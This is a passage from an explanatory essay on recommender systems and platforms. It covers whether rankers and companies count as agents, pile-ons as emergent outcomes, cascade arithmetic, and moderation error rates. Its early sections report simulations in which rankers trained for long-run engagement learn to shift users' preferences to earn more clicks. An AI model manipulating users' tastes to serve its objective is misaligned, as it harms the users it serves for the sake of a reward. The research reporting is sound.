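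| Ranker | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long run, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run ranker earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations were worth nothing when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted ranker shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less far, so a shift alone does not show that a ranker was trained to cause it.

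The penalised ranker lost points whenever its recommendations suited users' new tastes much better than the two comparison tastes. Its good results in the last two columns therefore follow partly from the penalty, and its engagement was 30% lower than the long-run ranker's. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of such penalties. People change their minds for good reasons, and a system designed to keep their preferences fixed would harm them in another way.

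Whether a long-run ranker is an agent depends on which of the three accounts of agency is used. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict the odd run of right-wing posts from Kasirzadeh and Evans's ranker by assuming that it wanted clicks over the whole session. The ranker also keeps a record of the user's reactions and has learned what each action is worth, so it meets List and Pettit's conditions in a modest way. But the finished policy is frozen, so if opposing posts stopped polarising people, it would keep showing them and lose clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that in general the training process is an agent and the policy it produces is not. A long-run ranker that engineers keep training on live users is therefore a simple kind of agent, with engagement as its goal.

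### What deployed feeds have shown

All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how users would change. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where a long-run ranker would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they note that real settings may differ. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their simulation shows that tampering is possible but reveals less about what it would look like on a real platform.

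The most relevant recent evidence is the 2023 field experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. According to the summary in *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026), X's algorithm promoted conservative content and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after the algorithm was switched off. This supports one arrow in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, from recommendations to lasting changes in the user. However, the same paper also cites a 2023 study in which changes to feed algorithms had no effect on attitudes.

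X's ranker might have promoted conservative posts simply because they drew immediate reactions, with the change in users' opinions as a by-product. The experiment on X does not show that the ranker promoted them because of that change. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the ranker with one trained on users whose opinions stayed fixed, which they could do in a simulation but not on a live platform. X's published score also consists of predictions about what a user will do on seeing one post, so it is more like the daily retrained model than a ranker trained on months of behaviour.

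Chitiva and Hernández present a mathematical model in which a platform tries to steer collective action towards a target by deciding who sees which posts. They assume this goal and work out what a platform could achieve with it, so their results are not evidence that any platform has it.

### The company and the whole platform

The company is the clearest agent of the five. Observers can predict much of what Facebook does by assuming that it wants revenue and active users. It also passes the causal test. In 2020, Zuckerberg was reluctant to weaken the score for reshares more widely because of the expected drop in the measure of meaningful social interactions. If tests had shown that the change would raise that measure, he would presumably have accepted it.

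Facebook meets List and Pettit's conditions too. It has representational states in its research findings and dashboards, and motivational states in the targets it sets for its teams. It uses both to make decisions in its launch reviews.

List and Pettit argue that a group's view can differ from the view of most of its members, and they illustrate this with a court of three judges. If they are right, "the company decided" can be more than shorthand for what some executives decided. The same thing could happen among three executives deciding whether to change a ranking formula. Suppose the executives agree that they should change the formula if it causes pile-ons and they can afford a remedy.

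| | Does the formula cause pile-ons? | Can the company afford a remedy? | Should it change the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for the change has majority support among the three executives, but two of them reject the change itself. If the company takes the majority view on all three questions, it contradicts itself. To be consistent, it could have the executives vote only on the reasons and accept the conclusion that follows. It would then change the formula even though two of the three executives oppose the change. A company that settles questions this way has a view of its own, which cannot be determined by counting its executives' opinions on the final question.

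The argument is weaker for a company where one person can overrule everyone else, since that person's goals then explain many decisions. But Facebook's News Feed team set its targets and calculated its weights through procedures that involved many people, and staff who had no part in choosing the targets continued to follow them.

A company can be an agent without believing everything its employees know. On List and Pettit's account, Facebook believed the 2018 finding that its ranking rewarded divisive posts only once the finding reached a process that could act on it. A company can therefore be ignorant of what its staff have written down, which may be a reason to criticise how it is organised. Whether the law should hold it responsible in such a case is a separate question.

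The whole platform, including its users, is a poor candidate for a single agent. The company wants revenue, a political party wants votes, and a user who replies to a stranger may only want to win an argument. Kenton and colleagues' procedure groups decisions by the quantity they serve, so it would normally find many separate agents here. But the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one of their examples, a piece of learning software is two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. Someone who modelled a platform using only "posts shown" and "total engagement" might also find a single agent, but would then wrongly expect users to help restore engagement when it fell.

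List and Pettit require a group agent to have a procedure for forming common beliefs or preferences, and the platform as a whole has none. Interactions among its members can still produce harmful patterns that the platform as a whole does not aim at.

| Candidate | Intentional stance | Causal test | List and Pettit's conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Adds nothing to the arithmetic | Fails | Met only loosely | Not an agent |
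| Model retrained daily | Of some use | Depends on how engineers select versions | Met only loosely | Borderline |
| Ranker trained for the long run | Useful | Training passes, frozen policy generally fails | Met modestly | A simple agent while training continues |
| Company | Useful | Passes | Met | An agent |
| Platform with its users | Misleading | Finds many agents | Not met | Not an agent |

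### Shah and Vendrov on recommenders and planning

AI safety researchers have argued over whether systems like these belong to the study of alignment. The argument began with *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post by Vendrov and Nixon on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon proposed that improving recommenders was among the best causes such people could take up, and they expected the work to help align much more capable future AI. They used "aligning" to mean bringing a recommender closer to users' values, including what users would want with more information and more time to think.

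The researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in a post on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that the core feature of AI alignment is that the system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations its designers had not seen before. He thought recommenders do not do this, so he expected little of the work on them to carry over to alignment. In his view, anyone worried about advanced AI would do better to work on it directly.

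Ivan Vendrov quoted this remark in the Effective Altruism Forum thread and called it the real crux. He was unsure what Shah meant by "deliberately and intentionally", but argued that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. These were then a small but growing fraction of recommenders, and he argued that they constantly met new situations because the world kept changing. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. He said that most reinforcement learning systems he knew of seemed to be repeating what had worked in the past, with possible exceptions among the very largest, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero.

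Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation partly supports both Vendrov and Shah. Their ranker carried out a sequence of steps that nobody had programmed, and it did so with new users, as one would expect from Vendrov's argument. But it had found the sequence by trying actions over many sessions and keeping those that worked, which fits Shah's description. A system can evidently learn to manipulate people without a real plan. Shah's point about whether control methods carry over may still hold, because methods that work on software that repeats past successes could fail on software that reasons its way to something new.

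Shah also doubted that recommenders were causing serious harm, and Vendrov conceded this point. In 2021 he and Nixon added a note to their post saying that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", but that their main argument did not depend on that evidence.

### Whether misalignment requires agency

Vendrov and Nixon's definition of alignment does not mention agency, so a fixed formula can be misaligned with its users under that definition. Christiano's definition depends on what a system is trying to do, and a fixed formula is not trying to do anything. People who disagree about whether feeds are misaligned may therefore agree on every fact about feeds but mean different things by "misaligned".

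A drawback of the broader use is that it counts every gap between what a system does and what someone wants as misalignment, so a badly timed traffic light is misaligned with drivers. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender told Vendrov and Nixon that he did not know what "aligned" meant or how to measure it. He wrote that people would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Another commenter answered that he had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they made him watch more than he wanted. The two commenters used different standards, and neither standard depended on whether the software had goals.

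The more serious loss is that people can no longer tell from the word "misaligned" how a system will respond to correction or which remedy to use. When engineers lower one weight in a fixed formula, the formula does not adapt to get replies some other way. But if they stop a long-run ranker from showing opposing posts in the middle of a session, further training may produce another way to make users more predictable. Engineers can fix the formula with a better weight, but to fix the ranker they have to change the reward or use a training method that hides the incentive.

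Saying that an algorithm wants something can also draw attention away from the company that runs it. A user who says X's algorithm wants people to quarrel describes a set of weights as if it were a person, although X's staff can change those weights whenever they choose.

Keeping the word only for agents also has a drawback, because it could exclude the feed that Twitter's users rated in 2023, which showed them political posts they did not want whether or not any part of the software was an agent. The broad use is reasonable if speakers say whose wishes they mean and whether the system would adapt to keep its results. In his remark about feeds, Altman did not say whether they would adapt in this way. If he meant that feeds pursue goals of their own against their users, the evidence from deployed systems does not yet support him.

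## Emergent outcomes and the case of pile-ons

A platform and its users together produce regular patterns, such as pile-ons, even though they are not a single agent. The main alternative to explaining these patterns in terms of goals is the sociotechnical account, which treats software, interface, staff and users as one system whose parts adapt to each other, and attributes outcomes to how those parts interact.

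In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan argues that a platform's outcomes arise from users, algorithms and staff responding to one another. People tend to explain the tone of Twitter by saying either that its users are too negative or that its algorithm rewards negativity, and he thinks each explanation leaves out half of what happens. American politicians, for example, became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got them more attention. Staff adapt too, by changing a rule or a ranking weight, and users then respond to the change. Narayanan concedes that researchers are far from being able to observe these loops in full, because their methods are immature and platforms give them too little access. An investigator who adopts his account therefore knows to examine users, the algorithm and staff decisions together, but can seldom say how much each contributed.

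*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and others, describes the mistakes that come from studying software meant to make fair decisions without considering its setting. One mistake, the framing trap, is to draw the boundary of the system too tightly. A score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may be fair as a score, but a judge decides what to do with it. Another, the ripple effect trap, is to forget that people behave differently once the technology arrives. Twitter's engineers could have confirmed in 2009 that the retweet button copied posts correctly without learning anything about how people would use it.

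The two accounts also differ on why remedies fail. An agent whose goal was pile-ons would work around a remedy itself. On the sociotechnical account, no part of the system aims for pile-ons, and a remedy fails because people pursuing their own aims work around it, for instance by posting a screenshot of a message they can no longer share.

### Emergence and surprise

An emergent outcome is a pattern in a system that arises from how its parts interact, without any part aiming at it. Narayanan's example is traffic, where adding a road to a network can slow everyone down. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox and can explain it with a standard calculation.

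Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns each morning on one of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. The drivers split evenly, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The council then opens a very short link between the midpoints of the two routes, which lets a driver take both narrow stretches and skip both wide ones. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow stretch takes only 40 minutes, so everyone uses the link. The journey now takes 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85.

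Neither the drivers nor the council wanted the extra 15 minutes, so the delay is emergent, even though it would not surprise anyone who had calculated it. If a faulty line of code sends every notification twice, the result may surprise the engineers, but it is not emergent because it comes from one faulty part.

Staff at a large platform can expect some posts to spread explosively in a given month, but they can't know which ones. Narayanan cites a study in which fewer than 1 in 100,000 tweets reached 1,000 retweets. He also cites a 2016 attempt to predict retweet counts, in which the best model explained no more than half of the variation and did hardly better than a model that ignored the tweets' content. So it may be true that nobody could have foreseen the pile-on over one woman's joke, even though pile-ons in general are predictable.

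### One rebuke and many

In 2013, a woman with 170 Twitter followers posted a few jokes from an airport on her way to South Africa, including one about race and AIDS. She received tens of thousands of angry replies, the psychologist Takuya Sawaoka writes in *Can Online Viral Outrage Change Hearts and Minds*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The story reached the news and her employer fired her, according to Stanford News' *When moral outrage goes viral, it can come across as bullying* (2018).

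Many people would approve of one reply telling someone that a joke was offensive. Sawaoka and his Stanford colleague Benoît Monin tested how that approval changes as the replies multiply. In the six experiments in *The Paradox of Viral Outrage*, 3,377 participants read a racist, sexist or unpatriotic post with outraged replies, then gave their impression of one of the repliers. The posts came from real scandals, with names and faces changed. One showed a charity worker making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence and respect at Arlington National Cemetery, where the United States buries its war dead.

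Participants who saw ten replies formed a worse impression of the same commenter than those who saw two, even when she had replied first and the others had followed on their own initiative. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, according to the science blogger Neuroskeptic in *Bad Mobs of Good People*. The effect is modest, but the pile-on tested was very small.

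Participants thought worse of the commenters because they felt sorrier for the offender. An up-and-coming comedian who had ridiculed overweight women got as much sympathy as an ordinary user, although participants thought his post could do more harm. They felt less sympathy for a man with links to a white supremacist organisation, but still saw the mass of replies to him as bullying.

Sawaoka and Monin concluded that "a collection of individually praiseworthy actions may cumulatively result in an unjust outcome". Their experiments measured how a pile-on looks to bystanders, who can be wrong about what is unjust. Participants were arguably wrong about the first commenter, who could not control what others did later. As Neuroskeptic points out, almost all the offending posts were meant as jokes, and nobody in the replies defended the offender, as some people usually would. But the results fit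 the idea of an emergent outcome, because participants objected to something in the ten replies together that they had not found in any single reply.

Bystanders' sympathy may do little to slow a pile-on, because the people taking part do not seem to share it. When the researchers asked participants to write their own condemnation of the offender first, those participants no longer minded the mass of outrage. Sawaoka and Monin later ran seven more studies with 3,406 people, which The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, has summarised. People who saw more outrage found it excessive and pitied the offender more, but they also thought it more normal to express condemnation. They also became angrier, Sawaoka writes in his SPSP essay. The anger and the pity roughly cancelled out, so they were no readier to condemn or punish the offender than people who had read only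 a couple of replies.

### What the senders know

People who join a pile-on often believe they are upholding a moral rule. Typically someone accuses the target of breaking the rule, an account with a large following shares the accusation, and followers who care about the rule write to the target. Their messages also show loyalty to their own group. *The Pin of Shame* (2025), a study of creators who pin an offensive comment where their audience will see it, describes public shaming as a way of enforcing norms. People may see an outsider's breach of a norm as a threat to their group's identity. The study adds that shaming can also be a way to challenge the powerful under repressive governments.

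Each sender in a pile-on knows about one message, while the target has to deal with all of them. If 2,000 people each write something that takes ten seconds to read, the target faces about five and a half hours of reading. In *The View from the Other Side*, Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman (2017) examined this difference in perspective by interviewing 13 members of Kotaku in Action, a Reddit forum for supporters of Gamergate, and observing the forum for more than 100 hours. They write that senders often use private channels, so a sender may not realise that hundreds of others are sending the same thing. The target can feel threatened even if no single message is seriously threatening. They conclude that it may be unreasonable to call every sender a harasser, even though harassment has occurred.

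Members of the forum stood to benefit from a narrow definition of harassment, and those who agreed to talk to academics were probably among its most moderate. But the point about private messages follows from how the channels work, so it does not depend on the members' honesty.

Blocking helps a target against one persistent stranger, and some members argued that messages from a single account are therefore not harassment. But blocking does not help against 2,000 strangers who write once each, because they have already finished by the time the target blocks them. Moderators who assess one message at a time have the same problem, because a message that breaks no rule by itself gives them no reason to act, however many others arrive with it.

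Public replies are easier to count, and platforms usually display the number, but seeing a large number does not necessarily hold people back. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study* describes eight investigations, some using real Twitter conversations and others experiments that varied the likes and retweets on a post. Viral posts made people feel more threatened and more inclined to respond with anger. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests how this could reinforce itself. A few people condemn someone, others see this and join in, and the growing group becomes more visible, until the punishment exceeds what would serve any purpose. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of online shaming and proposes experiments to test when it happens.

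Readers also misjudge how angry other people are. Brady, Luo and colleagues, in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had just posted and compared their answers with readers' estimates. Readers consistently inferred more outrage than the users had reported. In a pile-on, a thousand mildly annoyed people could therefore look furious to the target and to anyone deciding whether to join in.

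Offline, the size of a community limits how many people can punish someone. In a village of 150, a wrongdoer can face at most 149 critics, most of whom must keep living alongside them. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of research on moral psychology, argues that the human urge to punish wrongdoers evolved in such small groups and works badly among billions of internet users. The evolutionary part of this argument is hard to test, but the internet has clearly removed the limit that community size placed on the number of critics.

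### How likes teach people to express outrage

The crowd's habits also change over time, partly in response to the platform's feedback. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues investigated whether likes and shares train people to express outrage. They built an outrage classifier from 26,000 hand-labelled tweets. A tweet counted as outrage if it expressed feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with a reaction such as blame or a wish to punish.

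The researchers then applied the classifier to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's contested 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had removed by force from an overbooked plane. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. The estimate controls for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, as one would expect if they had already learned what their audience liked.

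Such records cannot prove that the likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues added two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets on an imitation of Twitter, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. They were told to collect as many likes as they could. In the first experiment, the outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more and more often, even if their feed had contained only neutral tweets. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead.

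People therefore learn from likes to post whatever their audience rewards. On the real Twitter, audiences often reward outrage, because outraged posts attract more likes and shares than neutral ones. The experiments may exaggerate the effect, since the researchers told participants to seek likes, whereas Twitter users have other reasons to post. The researchers also measured only what people wrote, and people can express outrage without feeling much of it.

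Ranking software affects what users learn from likes, because it influences how many people see a post and so how many can like it. Brady and colleagues note that designers can encourage outrage without intending to if they rank posts by engagement to make money, because outrage is engaging.

People also learn by watching others. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and likes influenced them less. They could presumably see from their feeds what was normal. Hiding the number of likes would probably make the least difference in these networks, where outrage is most common. But people who are quick to express outrage may also choose to follow extreme accounts, which may explain some of this pattern.

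### The arithmetic of a cascade

A rise of 2–3% is too small to matter for most posts, but it can matter for those close to the threshold at which posts can keep spreading.

Suppose each share of a post puts it in front of 100 new people, and each of them shares it with probability p. One share then leads on average to R = 100p further shares, each of those leads to R more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average total, counting the first share, is

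1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| Chance that a viewer shares | R | Average shares in all | Average views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50% | 0.50 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.90% | 0.90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.95% | 0.95 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.99% | 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 |

If each share of a post reaches 100 new viewers, an increase in the proportion who share it from 0.9% to 0.99%, or about one more viewer in 1,100, makes the average cascade ten times as large. If one viewer in 50 also writes to the author, the average number of messages she gets rises from 20 to 200. At a sharing rate of 1% or above, the calculated average cascade size has no limit, and a post can keep spreading until it runs out of new people.

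Individual posts vary widely around these averages. At 0.99%, more than a third of posts get no second share, while a few get thousands. The standard deviation is about 990 shares, ten times the average. Narayanan illustrates this with two simulations that use the same network and the same probability of resharing. The post reaches far more people in one than in the other, purely by chance. Cascades on real platforms are also less regular than the formula implies, because followers overlap and people lose interest in old posts.

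Under this formula, a small change in behaviour can produce a large change in outcome when R is close to 1. If people became 2% more willing to share a post with an R of 0.97, its average cascade would grow from 33 shares to 94. For a post with an R of 0.5, the same change would raise the average from 2 to 2.04. These figures are only an illustration, because Brady and colleagues measured how often people wrote outraged tweets, not how readily they shared them.

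The threshold also helps explain why reach collapsed in Narayanan's demotion simulation when the cut in visibility rose from 10% to 20%. The simulated post reached most of the network without demotion, but only the people closest to the author with the 20% cut. If a post's R is 1.2, a 10% cut lowers it to 1.08, so the post can still spread without limit. A 20% cut lowers it to 0.96, and the average cascade ends after 25 shares. For a post that starts at 0.99, even a 10% cut reduces the average from 100 shares to 9. Narayanan cautions that his own figures are unimportant and that the lesson is how abruptly reach can change.

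Companies usually try out a new feature on a small group of users, which can miss this effect. Suppose a new button makes people 10% more likely to share, and the company gives it to 1 user in 100. A post with an R of 0.9 passes mostly through people who lack the button, so its R rises only to 0.9009 and its average cascade from 10 shares to 10.1. Once everyone has the button, R is 0.99 and the average is 100. The team running the trial would correctly report a modest increase in sharing without having measured what that increase does to a cascade. Narayanan notes more generally that experiments on users assume each user behaves independently of the others, which is false for collective harms.

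### Spontaneous and organised attacks

Some mass attacks are planned. For *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job*, Doerfler, Forte and colleagues (2021) interviewed 17 academics, journalists and activists about online harassment. The paper describes raids, in which members of one online community agree to attack a target somewhere else, as users of the forum 4chan have done to YouTube videos. Attackers often begin by publishing the target's private details. Other pile-ons are "organic", meaning that one well-connected account sets off a crowd that nobody assembled. Many interviewees had experienced this kind.

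The organisers of a raid choose the target and use the platform to get the large number of hostile messages they want. For raids, the agent account gives the better prediction. If the platform slows down sharing, the organisers will probably switch to email or telephone calls, whereas a crowd that would have gathered by chance may never form.

The account that sets off an organic pile-on is a harder case. Its owner may have meant only to criticise a post, but an owner who has seen followers attack three earlier targets can foresee that it will happen again, and some owners may rely on it.

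Gamergate, the harassment campaign that alarmed the developer of the retweet button, seems to have included both planned and unplanned attacks. Kotaku in Action had a rule against organising attacks on individuals or other groups, which Jhaver and colleagues take as a sign that such attacks had been a problem there. Members blamed a few extremists and outside trolls who harassed both sides to make them fight. Since the movement had no leaders or membership list, supporters could disown any attacker. Jhaver and colleagues could not determine how common harassers were among supporters. Planned and spontaneous messages also look alike to the person who receives them.

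### Controls on quotes and replies

Several platforms have changed who can quote or reply to a post, partly to make pile-ons harder. A quote post shows someone else's post below the quoter's own comment. If the comment is scornful, the quoter's followers read it before the original post and can reach the original author with one tap.

In August 2020 Twitter began letting all users limit who could reply to their posts. In 2024 Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, began letting users detach their posts from quotes, so that a scornful comment stays up but no longer shows or links to the original post. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, had no quote posts for years because its founder believed they encouraged toxic behaviour. When it added them in 2025, it let users decide who could quote their posts and withdraw a post from a quote later.

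These controls act on different parts of a pile-on. Limiting replies reduces how many messages each thousand viewers send but does not stop the post from spreading. Detaching a quote removes one path to the target, but the target has to notice the quote first, and by then thousands may have read it. None of the controls prevents anyone from posting a screenshot.

According to results Twitter published from its test of reply limits, the limits prevented three potentially abusive replies on average and added one potentially abusive quote post. People therefore moved only part of their abuse elsewhere. These are the company's own figures, and they cover abuse in general rather than pile-ons specifically, so the limits might do much less, or much more, against a crowd of thousands.

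Comparing platforms would not show whether the newer controls work, because Bluesky and Mastodon have far fewer users than X, and people who dislike hostile crowds may be more likely to join them. A better test would introduce one of these controls in randomly chosen communities, then compare how many people there and in the other communities received, say, at least 500 hostile messages in a day. Researchers would need to randomize whole communities because a cascade passes through many users, and they would need a great many communities because pile-ons are rare. The closest real evidence is WhatsApp's report that forwarding fell after it imposed limits, but most forwarded messages are not attacks.

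Authors can also use platform features to start a pile-on. *The Pin of Shame* describes creators who use pinning, an ordinary feature that keeps a comment at the top of a discussion, to expose a commenter to their whole audience. The creator then has considerable influence over how far the shaming goes. A control that protects authors from their audience therefore does not protect a commenter whom an author has singled out.

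### What kind of outcome a pile-on is

Engagement ranking cannot be the whole cause of pile-ons, because Twitter had them before it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. The 2013 post by the woman at the airport could have reached her critics through retweets and news coverage. But Twitter also had a list of trending topics compiled by software, so an algorithm may still have contributed to the pile-on.

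Ranking can still make pile-ons larger. When it rewards predicted replies, including hostile ones, more people see the post after each share. To that extent, engagement ranking is working as designed when it enlarges a pile-on, because engineers built it to find posts that people will reply to. X's negative weights counteract this, but the research on pile-ons does not show the net effect.

It is accurate to call a pile-on misaligned with the designers' aims if the speaker specifies which designers and when. Retweet mobs, for example, were unintended in 2009 but tolerated by 2019. The term "misaligned" does not, however, explain how a pile-on happens.

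A pile-on is best described as an old practice that platforms have made much easier. People shamed rule-breakers long before the internet. Joining a crowd outside someone's house took an evening, the person inside could see who was there, and everyone present knew roughly how large the crowd was. A person can now join a pile-on in a few seconds, often under a false name, and may not know there is a crowd if they message the target privately. Strangers may also reward them with likes.

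There is reason to doubt that platforms merely reveal what people were already like. Near the threshold where sharing becomes self-sustaining, a slight reduction in the effort of sharing can turn a dozen rebukes into thousands, which is a different experience for the person being rebuked. Designers decide how much effort it takes to act on the wish to shame, even though the wish itself is part of human nature.

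### Whether emergence excuses everyone

A critic may object that attributing a pile-on to the interaction implies that nobody did it. Each sender wrote a sentence or two, an engineer built a button that most people like, and the executives never contacted the target.

This does not follow, because someone may be able to prevent an outcome that nobody intended. In the traffic example, no driver can shorten the journey alone, since going back to an old route would add five minutes to that driver's journey. But the council can restore the 65-minute journey for everyone by closing the link. Once it has seen the calculation, it cannot excuse the delay by calling it emergent.

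In a pile-on of 2,000 messages, a person who decides not to write spares the target only one. The company's servers record every message as it arrives, so its staff can know the total when the senders do not, and demoting the post slightly may be enough to stop it from spreading. Emergence can excuse a company that had no reason to expect its first pile-on, but it is a poor excuse once pile-ons have happened many times.

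Senders also bear some blame. A threat is wrong whether or not anyone else sends one. Someone who makes a civil criticism without knowing about the crowd is much less to blame, and the participants in Sawaoka and Monin's experiments were probably too hard on such people. Some accounts also have far more influence than others. If an ordinary share reaches 100 people, an account that shows a post to 50,000 reaches as many as 500 ordinary users would, and its owner can usually see the replies accumulating.

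If a platform tried to stop every pile-on by demoting any post that attracted sudden criticism, it would protect a minister caught lying as well as a woman who had made a clumsy joke. To tell the two apart, staff would have to judge whether the criticism was deserved, often within an hour and in a language they might not read. Executives can therefore have honest reasons for leaving some pile-ons alone. Those reasons do not justify failing to take steps that require no such judgement, such as warning people who are about to write to a stranger that 2,000 others already have.

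## Erroneous removals as mistakes, choices or misalignment

Moderation software deletes some posts that broke no rule. The staff who set a classifier's threshold roughly determine how many, even though each erroneous removal looks like an accident because nobody at the company wanted that particular post gone.

### How a threshold sets the number of mistakes

Suppose users publish 100 million posts, and 500,000 of them (0.5%) break a rule. A classifier with a low threshold catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other posts. With a higher threshold, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

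| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 450,000 | 350,000 |
| Violations left up | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 497,500 | 49,750 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 47% | 88% |

Although the classifier is right about 99.5% of harmless posts, most removals at the low threshold are mistakes because harmless posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1. Better software reduces the problem but can't eliminate it, since a joke and a threat may use the same words and reviewers disagree about hard cases. Some harmless posts will therefore score higher than some real violations, and a platform could avoid all erroneous removals only by removing almost nothing.

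Raising the threshold spares 447,750 harmless posts and leaves 100,000 more violations up, or about 4.5 posts spared for each extra violation. A company that keeps the low threshold therefore implicitly treats one missed violation as at least 4.5 times as bad as one wrongful removal, even if its staff never wrote that number down.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, W the harm of removing a harmless post, and M the harm of missing a violation. Removing the post has an expected harm of (1 − p)W, and leaving it up has an expected harm of pM. Removal does less harm when

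p > W / (W + M)

If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities that a post breaks the rules, removing posts that score above 0.85 treats a wrongful removal as about 5.7 times as bad as a missed violation. A threshold of 0.95 treats it as 19 times as bad. Staff can reasonably choose a high threshold for mild insults and a much lower one for images of child abuse.

The rarer an offence is, the larger the share of removals that are mistakes. If only 0.05% of the posts broke the rule, the high threshold would remove 35,000 posts rightly and 49,975 wrongly. The gravest offences are often rare, and a company also has the most reason to accept a low threshold for them. Some innocent people will then be accused of terrible things, and the company can expect this before it switches the software on.

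The trade-off between the two errors holds only for a given classifier and a given budget. If people reviewed all 399,750 posts removed at the high threshold, spending 30 seconds on each, it would take about 3,300 hours. If they caught nine in ten of the mistakes, only about 5,000 harmless posts would stay deleted, though the reviewers would also restore some real violations. The number of mistakes therefore depends on how much the company is willing to spend as well as on the threshold.

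### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, called Meta's move to higher thresholds in January 2025 "a tradeoff" between the two kinds of error. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam attacks.

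Meta said that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. It had switched off some automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds for others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It had also removed less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that removals for hateful content on Facebook fell to 3.4 million in the first quarter, the lowest since 2018, and that spam removals halved. Halving removals would halve the number of mistakes even if Meta's judgement had not improved. The digital rights organisation SMEX objected that Meta had also changed what counted as a violation, so the figures before and after January are hard to compare.

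The change had a drawback, as Zuckerberg had predicted, though judging by Meta's figures it was small at first. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 0.20–0.21%. But Meta had changed how its reviewers labelled samples in the meantime, and it attributed the latest increase to world events, so the later rise is weak evidence of the thresholds' effect.

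Meta began publishing a worldwide error rate in December 2025. It reports precision, the share of removals that were correct (the bottom row of the table above). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and added that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users published. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's count of wrongful removals that quarter as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across both. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

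Some of these mistakes don't follow from a threshold, and nobody accepted them as a tradeoff. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

To estimate precision, Meta's reviewers relabel a sample of removed content. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements. The method is sound, but Meta is evaluating its own decisions, and the figure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement. Reviewers also apply Meta's rules as written, so if a rule forbids something harmless, they will count its removal as correct.

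### Wrongful bans in 2025 and 2026

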